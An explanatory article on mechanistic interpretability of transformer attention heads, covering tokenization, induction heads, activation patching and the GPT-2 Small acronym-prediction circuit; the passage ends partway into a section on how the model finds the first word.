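# Attention heads that retrieve multi-token phrases in transformer language models

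## What an attention head does when the model predicts a token

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next, one small unit, or token, at a time. Its attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier in the text to the position where the model is making its prediction. For example, they can carry forward the information the model uses to repeat a person's name, complete a technical term or write an organisation's initials.

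Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, have traced some of these predictions to particular heads. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses the text "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO)" to introduce the task of predicting a three-letter acronym. The paper studies GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is tiny by current standards. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a researcher can test all 144 heads one by one. A head's label gives its layer and its place within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 8.11 is the twelfth head in the ninth layer.

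### Tokens, and phrases that run over several of them

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. GPT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text, so common strings end up as one token and rare ones stay in pieces. Sennrich and his co-authors adapted it because machine translation systems limited to a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words could not write any others. A system that works with pieces can assemble words that were not in its training data.

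The resulting splits can look arbitrary. In the GPT-2 examples from the written guide *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), " the" with its leading space is one token, number 262 in the vocabulary, while "Tokenization" is two. The same word can also split differently depending on whether a space comes before it. In an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, as after an opening quotation mark. Acronyms vary too. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer splits only 2,740 of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations into three separate letters.

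In this example, each word of "The Chief Executive Officer" is assumed to be one token, and the acronym "CEO" is assumed to be three, "C", "E" and "O", though a real tokenizer may well keep such a common string whole. A multi-token phrase is an expression that has one meaning as a whole and that the tokenizer splits into two or more tokens, so both the title and its acronym qualify here.

The model predicts one token per run. To write "CEO" it runs three times, and each run depends on a different earlier word: " Chief" for the first letter, " Executive" for the second and " Officer" for the third. To expand the acronym, the model has to produce " Chief" before either of the other two words is in the text, and " Chief" could also begin "Chief Financial Officer". Some part of the model has to keep track of which phrase is being written, or how much of it has been written so far.

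### The residual stream and the logits

At every token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position.) Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back in. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

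Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons). In the attention part, several heads work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. The MLP then processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, and each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The residual stream at " Officer" can therefore hold information from " Chief", but not the reverse.

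After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the current position by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP, although a rescaling step called layer normalization complicates this slightly. We can therefore ask how much a single head added to the logit for "C".

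### One head, step by step

Take the text "The Chief Executive Officer (", where the next token should be "C". A head at the position of the bracket multiplies the residual stream there by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, *q*. From each position *j* that it can read, it computes a key, *k*ⱼ, with the matrix W_K, and a value, *v*ⱼ, with the matrix W_V. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers. Four steps follow:

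1. Score each position: *s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors.
2. Turn the scores into weights with softmax: *a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ₘ).
3. Add up the values by weight: *r* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ.
4. Project the result back into the residual stream: *h* = W_O *r*.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the matrix form of the first three steps for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*)V. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores in a range where the softmax still passes useful gradients back during training. Most pictures of attention show the weights from the second step, which are called the attention pattern.

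In a small example with invented numbers, *d* is 4, so √*d* is 2, and the query at the bracket is (2, 0, 2, 0). The example leaves out "The" and the bracket itself, which a real head could also read, to keep the sums short.

| Earlier position | Key | *q* · *k* | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Chief" | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| " Executive" | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
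| " Officer" | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

Let the values be (1, 0, 0) for " Chief", (0, 1, 0) for " Executive" and (0, 0, 1) for " Officer". The weighted sum is (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). Suppose W_O and the unembedding together add 5 points to the logit of "C" for each unit of the first number, and do the same for "E" with the second number and "O" with the third. The head then adds 4.22 points to "C", 0.57 to "E" and 0.21 to "O", which raises "C" by 3.65 points relative to "E".

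Once the model has written "C", the same head runs again at the new position with a new query. If that query best matches the key at " Executive", the head will favour "E".

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The matrices W_Q and W_K affect only how much the head attends to each position, while W_V and W_O affect only what it writes from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two separable mechanisms. The first is the QK circuit, built from the product of W_Q and W_K, and the second is the OV circuit, the product W_O W_V.

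Either circuit can change while the other stays fixed. If the scores of " Chief" and " Executive" in the example above were swapped, the head would add 4.22 points to "E" and only 0.57 to "C", with no change to its OV circuit. If instead the attention weights stayed the same but the OV circuit raised the whole word " Chief" rather than its first letter, the head would copy a word instead of helping to spell an acronym.

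In the small models they studied, Elhage and colleagues sometimes found heads that attend from the fragment "R" back to the complete token " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". The QK circuit matches the fragment to a word it might begin, and the OV circuit converts that word into the part that follows the fragment.

The split also produces mistakes. In a one-layer model, a head may make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It attends to "keep" in both cases, and what it writes depends only on "keep", so it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in". Models with more layers can avoid this because later heads compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already includes the output of earlier heads. The key at " Executive" can then include the fact that " Chief" came just before it.

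### Testing whether a head causes a prediction

An attention weight of 0.844 on " Chief" is, on its own, weak evidence of why the model writes "C". A head's weights always add up to one, so it places its attention somewhere even when it contributes nothing useful. Its OV circuit may write something unrelated to the letter. Another head may already supply "C", or may push the logit back down.

Experiments show that attention weights are an unreliable guide to what affects a model's prediction. Kadem and Zheng review several studies from 2019, including one in which Jain and Wallace replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and could still get the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes severely degraded the output. Voita and colleagues pruned whole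 heads and found that those with high weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important. Attention patterns can still help find candidate heads with little computation, but showing that a candidate matters requires changing what the head writes and checking whether the prediction changes.

Researchers usually measure that change with the logit difference, which is the score, or logit, of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. After the bracket, it could be the logit of "C" minus the logit of "E". García-Carrasco and colleagues subtract the logit of the highest-scoring wrong capital letter, and GPT-2 Small averaged a difference of 2.22 on their 800 test prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when several disagree. Subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises all capital letters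 equally, and a head that adds two points to "C" alone raises the difference by two points whatever the other heads have done. By their account, the same two points can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also grows when only the wrong token's logit falls, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from a run on a different prompt. A researcher first runs the model on "The Deputy Executive Officer (" and saves the head's output at the bracket. The researcher then runs "The Chief Executive Officer (", replaces the head's output at the bracket with the saved one, and measures the logit of "C" minus the logit of "D". If this difference shrinks, the head was carrying information about the first word. The two prompts are otherwise identical,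 so the test cannot detect heads that respond only to what they share, such as the fact that an acronym is due. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the head's output is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the original into the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and antithesis, uses activation patching and scores each patch by its effect on the logit difference between "able" and "unable".

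Ablation removes a component's contribution. In practice something has to stand in for the missing output, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers have not agreed on what. Three replacements are common:

- **Zero ablation** sets the head's output at the bracket to zeros. In the numerical example, "C" loses its 4.22 points.
- **Mean ablation** substitutes the head's average output over many acronym prompts. The head still adds whatever it adds to all of them, but nothing specific to " Chief".
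- **Resample ablation** substitutes the head's output from another prompt, say "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", and checks whether "C" still comes out ahead.

Papers use the terms "ablation" and "patching" differently. In their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "ablation" for removal and "patching" for replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda also call patching from an altered prompt into the original "resample ablation". All of these interventions can give misleading results, for example when other heads compensate for the missing one.

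### Repeating, shortening and recovering a phrase

A model can use an earlier phrase in three different ways, and they make different demands on a head.

Repetition is the simplest case. When a text that has already mentioned "The Chief Executive Officer" reaches "The Chief" again, the next token should be " Executive". A head can predict this by finding the earlier " Chief" and promoting the token that came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes heads of this type, called induction heads, which promote "sat on the mat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

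To shorten a phrase like "The Chief Executive Officer" to its initials, a head has to attend to the right word and write its first letter, then do the same for the next word. It can't just copy the letters, because "C", for example, is not a separate token in the phrase.

Recovery goes the other way, from "CEO" or a cue such as "the person who runs the company" to "Chief Executive Officer". The cue may share no tokens with the phrase, so a search for an exact match finds nothing. The phrase may also be missing from the text, in which case the model can only supply it from what it learned in training. This memory also complicates experiments on acronyms. A model that saw "CEO" many thousands of times in training could produce it without using the words in the prompt, so García-Carrasco and colleagues tested GPT-2 on invented names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)".

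## Copying a phrase one token at a time

A text about birds mentions a waxwing, and the tokenizer splits the name into "w", "ax" and "wing". (A real tokenizer may split it differently, and the example ignores leading spaces.) Some sentences later, "w" appears again. A token induction head, the type of head that predicted " Executive" after a repeated " Chief" above, can help the model write "ax" and then "wing".

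### How two heads complete "waxwing"

The head has to attend to the earlier "ax", but at first nothing in the residual stream at that position connects it with "w". If the head searched for "w", it would attend to the earlier "w" and copy "w" again.

A head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information about which token came before each position. Researchers call it a previous-token head because it attends to the position just before the current one, whatever the tokens are. At "ax", it reads "w" and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. Later layers can tell this copy apart from the embedding of "ax" itself. At "wing", the head does the same with "ax".

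The token induction head sits in a later layer. At the new "w", it works as follows:

1. It computes a query from the current token, "w".
2. Its QK circuit compares the query with the predecessor marks. The best match is at "ax", which carries the mark "w".
3. It attends to "ax", and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token at that position, which is "ax".

The model writes "ax" and runs again, with "ax" as the current token. If the earlier sentence began "The waxwing flew", the next steps look like this:

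| Current token | Where the head attends | Predecessor mark there | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "w" | "ax" | "w" | "ax" |
| "ax" | "wing" | "ax" | "wing" |
| "wing" | "flew" | "wing" | "flew" |

Neither head holds "waxwing" at any point. The name comes back because each token the model writes becomes the next query. The rule also has no way of telling where the name ends, so if the new sentence should continue "waxwing sang", other parts of the model have to outweigh "flew". (Concept induction heads work differently: they attend to the end of an earlier word and copy its meaning as a unit.)

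The same rule applies to any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues stress that an induction head does not memorise a table of n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens). A model can therefore repeat an invented name that was not in its training data.

The whole mechanism is visible in the weights of a very small model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs to recall which label had followed an item. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the current item against what the first had copied, and the output layer turned the result into a prediction. The team proved that training can change only 19 independent quantities in a simplified version of this model. Three of them, one for each step, were enough to form the induction head.

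### Measuring it on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the formula for the prefix-matching score, which in simplified notation is:

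PS = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), for *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*

Here *n* is the length of the random sequence before its repetition, and *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. With *n* = 50, position 51 repeats the token at position 1, so the formula takes the weight from position 51 to position 2, then from 52 to 3, and so on, and averages all 50 weights. A perfect induction head would score 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly over every position it could read would score about 0.014.

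Testing with random tokens prevents a model from relying on memorised phrases. After "Chamber of", a model can predict "Commerce" from its training, even if the phrase has not appeared earlier in the text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports heads that had memorised n-grams, including one that was active on set phrases like this. When the second half of a random sequence repeats the first, the model cannot predict the first half, so it must be using that half if it predicts the second.

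The score covers only the QK circuit, so Aoyama and colleagues also pass each head's output through the unembedding to measure how much it adds to the logit of the correct token. This measures only the head's direct contribution, not its effects through later layers. The two measures correlated strongly in their models.

### The evidence of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. This fits the mechanism, because the match depends on information that an earlier layer has to write.

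Olsson and colleagues followed in 2022 with a study of 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations. They asked the broader question of whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in a model's loss (its prediction error) from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. In small attention-only models, removing the heads made this drop much smaller, and the team rated the evidence as strong and causal. In small models with MLPs, they rated the evidence as strong and causal that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but only as medium that they account for most of it.

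For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. The heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Anything else the models learned then would show the same correlation, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their results could be confounded.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) measures each head's causal contribution to induction in Pythia-160M, a model with MLPs. It uses path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the model. Heads 5.0, 4.6, 5.7, 9.0 and 5.6 stood out. This is useful evidence about which heads do the copying, though the model is very small.

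### When the same token has two earlier continuations

A sequence of 50 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 rarely contains the same token twice, so the current token nearly always has a single earlier continuation. In ordinary text, it can have several. Suppose the text contains both "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and "relaxation", which it splits into "rel", "ax" and "ation". If the model is writing "waxwing" again and has just produced "w" and "ax", the next token should be "wing", although "ation" has also followed "ax" earlier in the text.

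A head that matches only the current token gives "wing" and "ation" the same score, because both carry the predecessor mark "ax". A head that also compares the token before "ax" can score them differently. The table below uses invented numbers and leaves out all other positions. Each matching token adds 2 to the score.

| Candidate | Tokens before it | One-token match: score | Weight | Two-token match: score | Weight |
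|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wing" | "w", "ax" | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.88 |
| "ation" | "rel", "ax" | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.12 |

If the head adds 5 points to a token's logit for each unit of attention, the one-token match gives both candidates 2.5 points, so the logit difference is zero. The two-token match gives "wing" 4.4 points and "ation" 0.6.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can work this way for a context of any fixed length *k*. In the construction, each of *k* heads in the first layer copies the token from a different position, from one place back to *k* places back. A single head in the second layer then compares the current context with every earlier one, and its attention weights grow exponentially with the number of matching tokens.

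If the bonus for each match were 6 instead of 2 in the example, "wing" would get about 400 times as much attention as "ation", and the head would in effect count only exact two-token matches. But long exact matches are rare. If "w" followed by "ax" had not appeared earlier in the text, the head would have no exact match to use. A smaller bonus lets partial matches on "ax" alone contribute more. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences in which the next token depended on the previous *k*, and the models learned the predicted attention patterns. The models matched or outperformed classical counting methods in settings where giving weight to partial matches should help.

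A longer match does not help when the competing phrases begin with the same words. If a text has mentioned both "The Chief Executive Officer" and "The Chief Financial Officer", a head that matches on "The Chief" will find a two-token match in each.

### Heads that match several tokens

Akyürek and colleagues, in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), found a trained model that matches two tokens. They randomly generated small artificial languages and trained transformers to continue a series of examples from previously unseen languages. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token. Together they gave each position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 used this information to find the right continuation, so on an input of the form "ABC … AB" it attended to C.

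This arrangement stacks previous-token heads in successive layers, while D'Angelo and colleagues place them in the same layer. Both arrangements give the later head a longer context to match.

Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the attention pattern alone does not show that the model predicts from n-gram statistics, so they also compared the predictions of a larger transformer with those of simpler methods. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The transformer's predictions were 0.21 away from those of a model that counts three-token sequences and 0.36 away from the true probabilities of the language. A two-layer transformer was closer to a model that counts two-token sequences. These comparisons and the attention patterns are both consistent with the use of n-gram statistics, but neither involves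 changing a head and checking the effect on the prediction.

Kissane and colleagues, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found a similar division in GPT-2 Small, which was trained on ordinary text. They wanted to know why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's output into separate features, they found evidence that head 5.1 mainly responds to long matches and head 5.5 to short ones. They then checked this without the autoencoder.

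On random sequences, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 when only one token matched. Head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 with one matching token and more than 0.7 with two or more. The team also took real passages of the form "ABC … AB" and replaced "A" with a random token, so that only "B" still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 kept a score of 0.43. In the waxwing example, if the "w" before the second "ax" were changed, head 5.1 would largely stop attending to "wing", but head 5.5 would often still attend to it. This is good evidence of what each head matches, but it measures attention, not the effect on the next token.

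Kissane and colleagues also studied a feature in a two-layer model that activates when "board" should come next by induction. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the text had the right pattern but the feature stayed inactive. Often, another token was more likely to come next.

Even matching several tokens doesn't fully explain how heads choose between earlier occurrences. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares a set of 16 copying heads with a simple rule, which picks the earlier occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases they differed and the heads were right. There, the occurrence that the heads used generally shared no preceding token with the current position, and it was usually not the most recent one either. So the heads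 must be using something besides exact matches, possibly similarity of meaning. (Olsson and colleagues had already suggested that induction heads can make "fuzzy" matches between similar tokens.)

### How copying heads form during training

Copying heads tend to appear suddenly. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman and colleagues trained small attention-only models on sequences governed by three-token patterns and saw long plateaus in the loss followed by sharp drops. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs and finally of triples.

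The softmax may be part of the reason. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer network that has to output the token before each position, as a previous-token head does. With softmax attention, the loss dropped abruptly once the training set reached about 300 examples. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the copying pattern developed gradually.

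In realistic training, the timing is surprisingly predictable. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size *B* (the number of text chunks per training update) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens per chunk), and fitted this formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads emerge:

*N* = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

With batches of 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens each, the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 512 chunks per batch, they should appear after about 407 million tokens but only 780 updates. Larger batches therefore require fewer updates but more text. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

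The training text must also contain enough repetition for induction heads to form. They did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens. More frequent repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they emerged.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, reach a different conclusion about size. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations per size, on a prompt that lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then starts again. On average, larger models learned to repeat the sequence earlier in training, and some of the smallest never did. Among models of the same size, when they learned it varied widely with the initialisation.

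The two results may be compatible because they concern the timing of different events. Aoyama and colleagues look for when a head's attention pattern starts to form, while Baherwani and colleagues look for when the correct token becomes the model's top prediction on one prompt. In a model that Aoyama and colleagues followed closely, accuracy rose slightly later than the attention score. The counting prompt also isolates copying less well than random tokens do, since a model may have learned in training that 9 follows 8.

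Baherwani and colleagues provide causal evidence that attention patterns are the bottleneck. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that solved the task into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. The important heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, and the task required both.

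Context length has opposite effects in two of these studies. In the toy model of Muşat and colleagues, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, while Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads emerge after fewer training updates when contexts are longer. The difference probably comes from the tasks. The toy model makes one prediction per sequence, so a longer context only adds wrong items to choose from. In natural text, a longer context also contains more repetitions to learn from.

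Models can take much longer to learn when not to copy. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". In one such prompt, "big one zud" is written as "zud-or-um", and the model must produce the form for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". Copying the ending of the closest example instead gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one.

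In OLMo-2-7B, the requested word began to influence the choice more than the closest example did at some point between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. The model began to pick the right answer more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and to write the correct form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. Disabling the heads that most favoured the copied answer made that answer less likely, but models that had preferred it still did; suppressing a copy does not by itself enable a model to build a new phrase from its parts.

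### Moving the copying to a separate output

Copying is a large part of a language model's task. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, estimate that about 60 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, appear earlier in their 4,000-token context. They gave the model a second output that can point directly at an earlier token.

This copying output scores every earlier position with queries and keys, much as an attention head does. It then adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token, which gives a probability for each token in the context. The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

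*p*(token) = (1 − λ) × *p*_ordinary(token) + λ × *p*_copy(token)

The model computes a new λ at each position. If λ is 0.6, and the ordinary output gives "ax" a probability of 0.1 while the copying output gives it 0.9, its final probability is 0.58. When nothing in the context is worth copying, λ can fall close to zero.

Godey and Artzi then tested whether the rest of the model, the backbone, still learned induction heads. They counted the heads with an induction score above 0.3 on 128-token sequences, each made of 64 random tokens repeated once. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads. The backbones of the copy-paste models had 4, and one of these usually accounted for most of the induction behavior.

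The copy-paste models were nevertheless better at copying. If at least some layers of the backbone could attend to the whole context, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly.

Godey and Artzi conclude that the new output takes over copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. The comparison supports this because the extra output is the main difference between the models. But the count of copying heads depends on a threshold, and a head just below it, at 0.29, may still help with copying. Ablating the four remaining heads would show how much the backbone still contributes.

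The extra output also changes how the backbone learns. When Godey and Artzi stopped the output's training signal from reaching the backbone, the model lost most of its improvement in general performance. Like an induction head, the extra output points to one token at a time, so it would still need three steps to write "waxwing". Godey and Artzi suggest copying whole spans as a next step.

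## Building an acronym from the words it stands for

A token induction head can help GPT-2 repeat "The Cane Knee Lender", but it can't shorten the phrase to "CKL". The " L" at the start of " Lender" includes a space, so GPT-2 treats it as a different token from the "L" at the end of "CKL". The "L" without a space may not appear anywhere in the text, so the head may have no exact match to copy. A head has to find the right word and then convert its capital letter to the version without a space.

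García-Carrasco and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small builds an acronym from the words it stands for. Theirs is the most detailed causal account so far of heads that link a phrase to its abbreviation. They found a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) made up of eight of the model's 144 attention heads. Four of these, which they call letter mover heads, account for most of the circuit's performance. Later studies use the circuit to check automated interpretability methods.

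### The test prompts

The team invented phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper" by combining common nouns at random. They started with a list of 6,775 nouns and kept the 381 that GPT-2 splits into exactly two tokens, where the first token is a space followed by the capital letter. For example, " Cane" becomes " C" and "ane".

For the acronyms, they began with the 2,740 combinations that GPT-2 splits into three single letters. Few common nouns begin with X, Q or U, so they dropped acronyms containing those letters, which left 1,154. (The paper later gives the number of available acronyms as 152, without explaining the difference.) They then built 800 prompts by choosing an acronym and drawing a random noun for each letter.

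These rules give every prompt the same layout, so the first word's capital and the bracket are always in the same positions. This makes activation patching straightforward, since a head's output at one position in one prompt corresponds to its output at the same position in any other.

The rules also make the prompts unusual, so the team ran a check with made-up words, each a capital letter followed by one to three random lowercase tokens. The results were the same, so the circuit does not depend on real nouns or on words of exactly two tokens.

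GPT-2 Small's logit difference on these prompts averages 2.22, so the correct letter is typically about nine times as probable as the most likely wrong capital letter. If those two letters were the only options, the correct one would have a probability of 90.2 per cent. The paper calls this figure a "probability difference", but it is calculated from the average logit difference and is not a measured success rate.

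### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

To predict the "L" in "CKL", the model could use the third word, the first two words, or the letters it has already written. García-Carrasco and colleagues changed each of these separately and patched activations from the altered prompt into the original run. They did the same for predicting the first and second letters where possible.

| Part changed | Altered prompt | Effect of patching |
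|---|---|---|
| None | "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" | |
| Current word | "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK" | Logit difference falls by up to 5 points |
| Previous words | "The Ego Icy Lender (CK" | A much smaller fall |
| Previous letters | "The Cane Knee Lender (BJ" | A larger fall than for the previous words |

The first experiment patched the whole residual stream at one position and one layer to show where the relevant information is at each depth. When the current word was changed, patching the position of " L" in the early layers had the largest effect. A fall of 5 points is more than twice the average logit difference, enough to put a wrong letter well ahead.

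From layer 8 onwards, the effect moved to the last letter written so far, the "K" in "(CK", where the model predicts the next token. Something in these layers must therefore carry the letter from the word to the acronym. When the team patched attention heads individually, 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 stood out for all three letters. Patching the MLPs had little effect.

The fall was larger for the third letter than for the first. The team attributes this to the model having more context and being more confident by the third letter, which leaves more room for a fall.

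Changing the previous words revealed a weaker and more diffuse flow of information. In layers 1 and 2, information about " K" moves forward to " L". From about layer 5, it moves on to the "K" in the acronym. Many heads each contribute a little to this.

Changing the previous letters had a larger effect, which appeared in every layer at the position of the last letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the model can get the previous letter either from the word " Knee", through several heads, or directly from the "K" it has just written. The direct route is simpler, which would explain why changing the words had less effect.

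The altered prompt removes the model's place in the phrase, but it also makes the text look less like an acronym, because "BJ" does not match "Cane Knee". This mismatch could cause some of the fall. A prompt that changed the words and letters together, so that they still matched, would help separate the two effects.

### The eight heads

The team sorted the heads into three groups. The table shows what each group does when the model predicts the "L" in "CKL".

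| Heads | Where they write | Where they mainly attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 (fuzzy previous-token heads) | " L" in the phrase | Tokens just before it | Information about " K" |
| 5.8 | "K" in the acronym | "nee" and " L" | The information about " K" that the earlier heads left there |
| 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 (letter mover heads) | "K" in the acronym | " L" | A higher logit for "L" |

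The previous-token heads are "fuzzy" because their attention is less exact than that of the heads that help copy "waxwing". This may be useful here because the token just before " L" is "nee", so a head that attended only to the previous token would miss " K". Information about " K" has to reach " L" either directly from two tokens back or through "nee".

The groups also overlap. Heads 8.11 and 10.10 are letter movers, but patching shows that they also help head 5.8 bring information about the previous word to the acronym. The attention patterns of 9.9 and 10.10 fit this, since both heads attend strongly to "nee" as well as " L". Head 8.11 has the cleanest pattern of the four letter movers.

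### Predicting the third letter

When the model has written "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the circuit produces "L" as follows:

1. In layers 1 to 4, the fuzzy previous-token heads add information about " K" to the residual stream at " L".
2. In layer 5, head 5.8 works at the position of the last letter, "K". It attends to "nee" and " L" and brings back the information about " K".
3. In layer 8, head 8.11 computes its query at the same position. The residual stream there now contains the written "K" and the information from head 5.8. The query matches the key at " L" best, so the head attends mostly to " L".
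4. The OV circuit of head 8.11 converts " L" into "L" and raises its logit.
5. Heads 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 do much the same in the later layers, and "L" ends up with the highest score.

The acronym is then complete. One run earlier, when the last letter was "C", the same letter movers attended mainly to " K".

Step 3 resembles the matching in a token induction head. The representation at " L" includes information about the capital before it, and the query at "K" matches a capital that followed " K". García-Carrasco and colleagues support this with patching and attention patterns, but they did not decompose the QK circuit to show which parts of the query and key match.

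Acronyms with a repeated letter would be a good test. In "The Cane Cliff Lender (CC", both "Cliff" and "Lender" follow a word that begins with C, so matching on the last letter alone would not favour either C or L as the next letter. The model would also have to use the letter before it, or keep track of how many letters it has written. The paper gives no separate results for such cases.

### What the letter movers write

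To see what the letter movers write, the team looked directly at their weights.

They took the embedding of each capital letter, passed it through a head's OV circuit and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix. The product shows how much the head would add to each letter's logit if it attended only to the input letter. If these values are arranged in a grid, with input letters along one side and output letters along the other, a head that copies letters would have its highest values on the diagonal.

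The diagonal was faint in the grid for head 8.11, but adding the grids of all four letter movers made the diagonal clear for capitals with a leading space, such as the " L" in " Lender". The heads convert these into the same capitals without the space, which is the form used in the acronym.

This analysis uses none of the 800 prompts, so its result can't depend on how the team chose them. But it assumes that the heads read the original embedding of " L". By layer 8, earlier layers have added a lot to the residual stream at that position, so the heads' actual output may differ.

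A measurement on the prompts partly addresses this gap by showing that head 8.11's output raised the logit of the correct letter more when the head attended more to the correct capital. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that the heads copy letters.

### How the model finds the first word

When the text ends in "The Cane Knee Lender (", the model has no previous letter of the acronym to work from, so it needs some information about position to find the first of three capitals.

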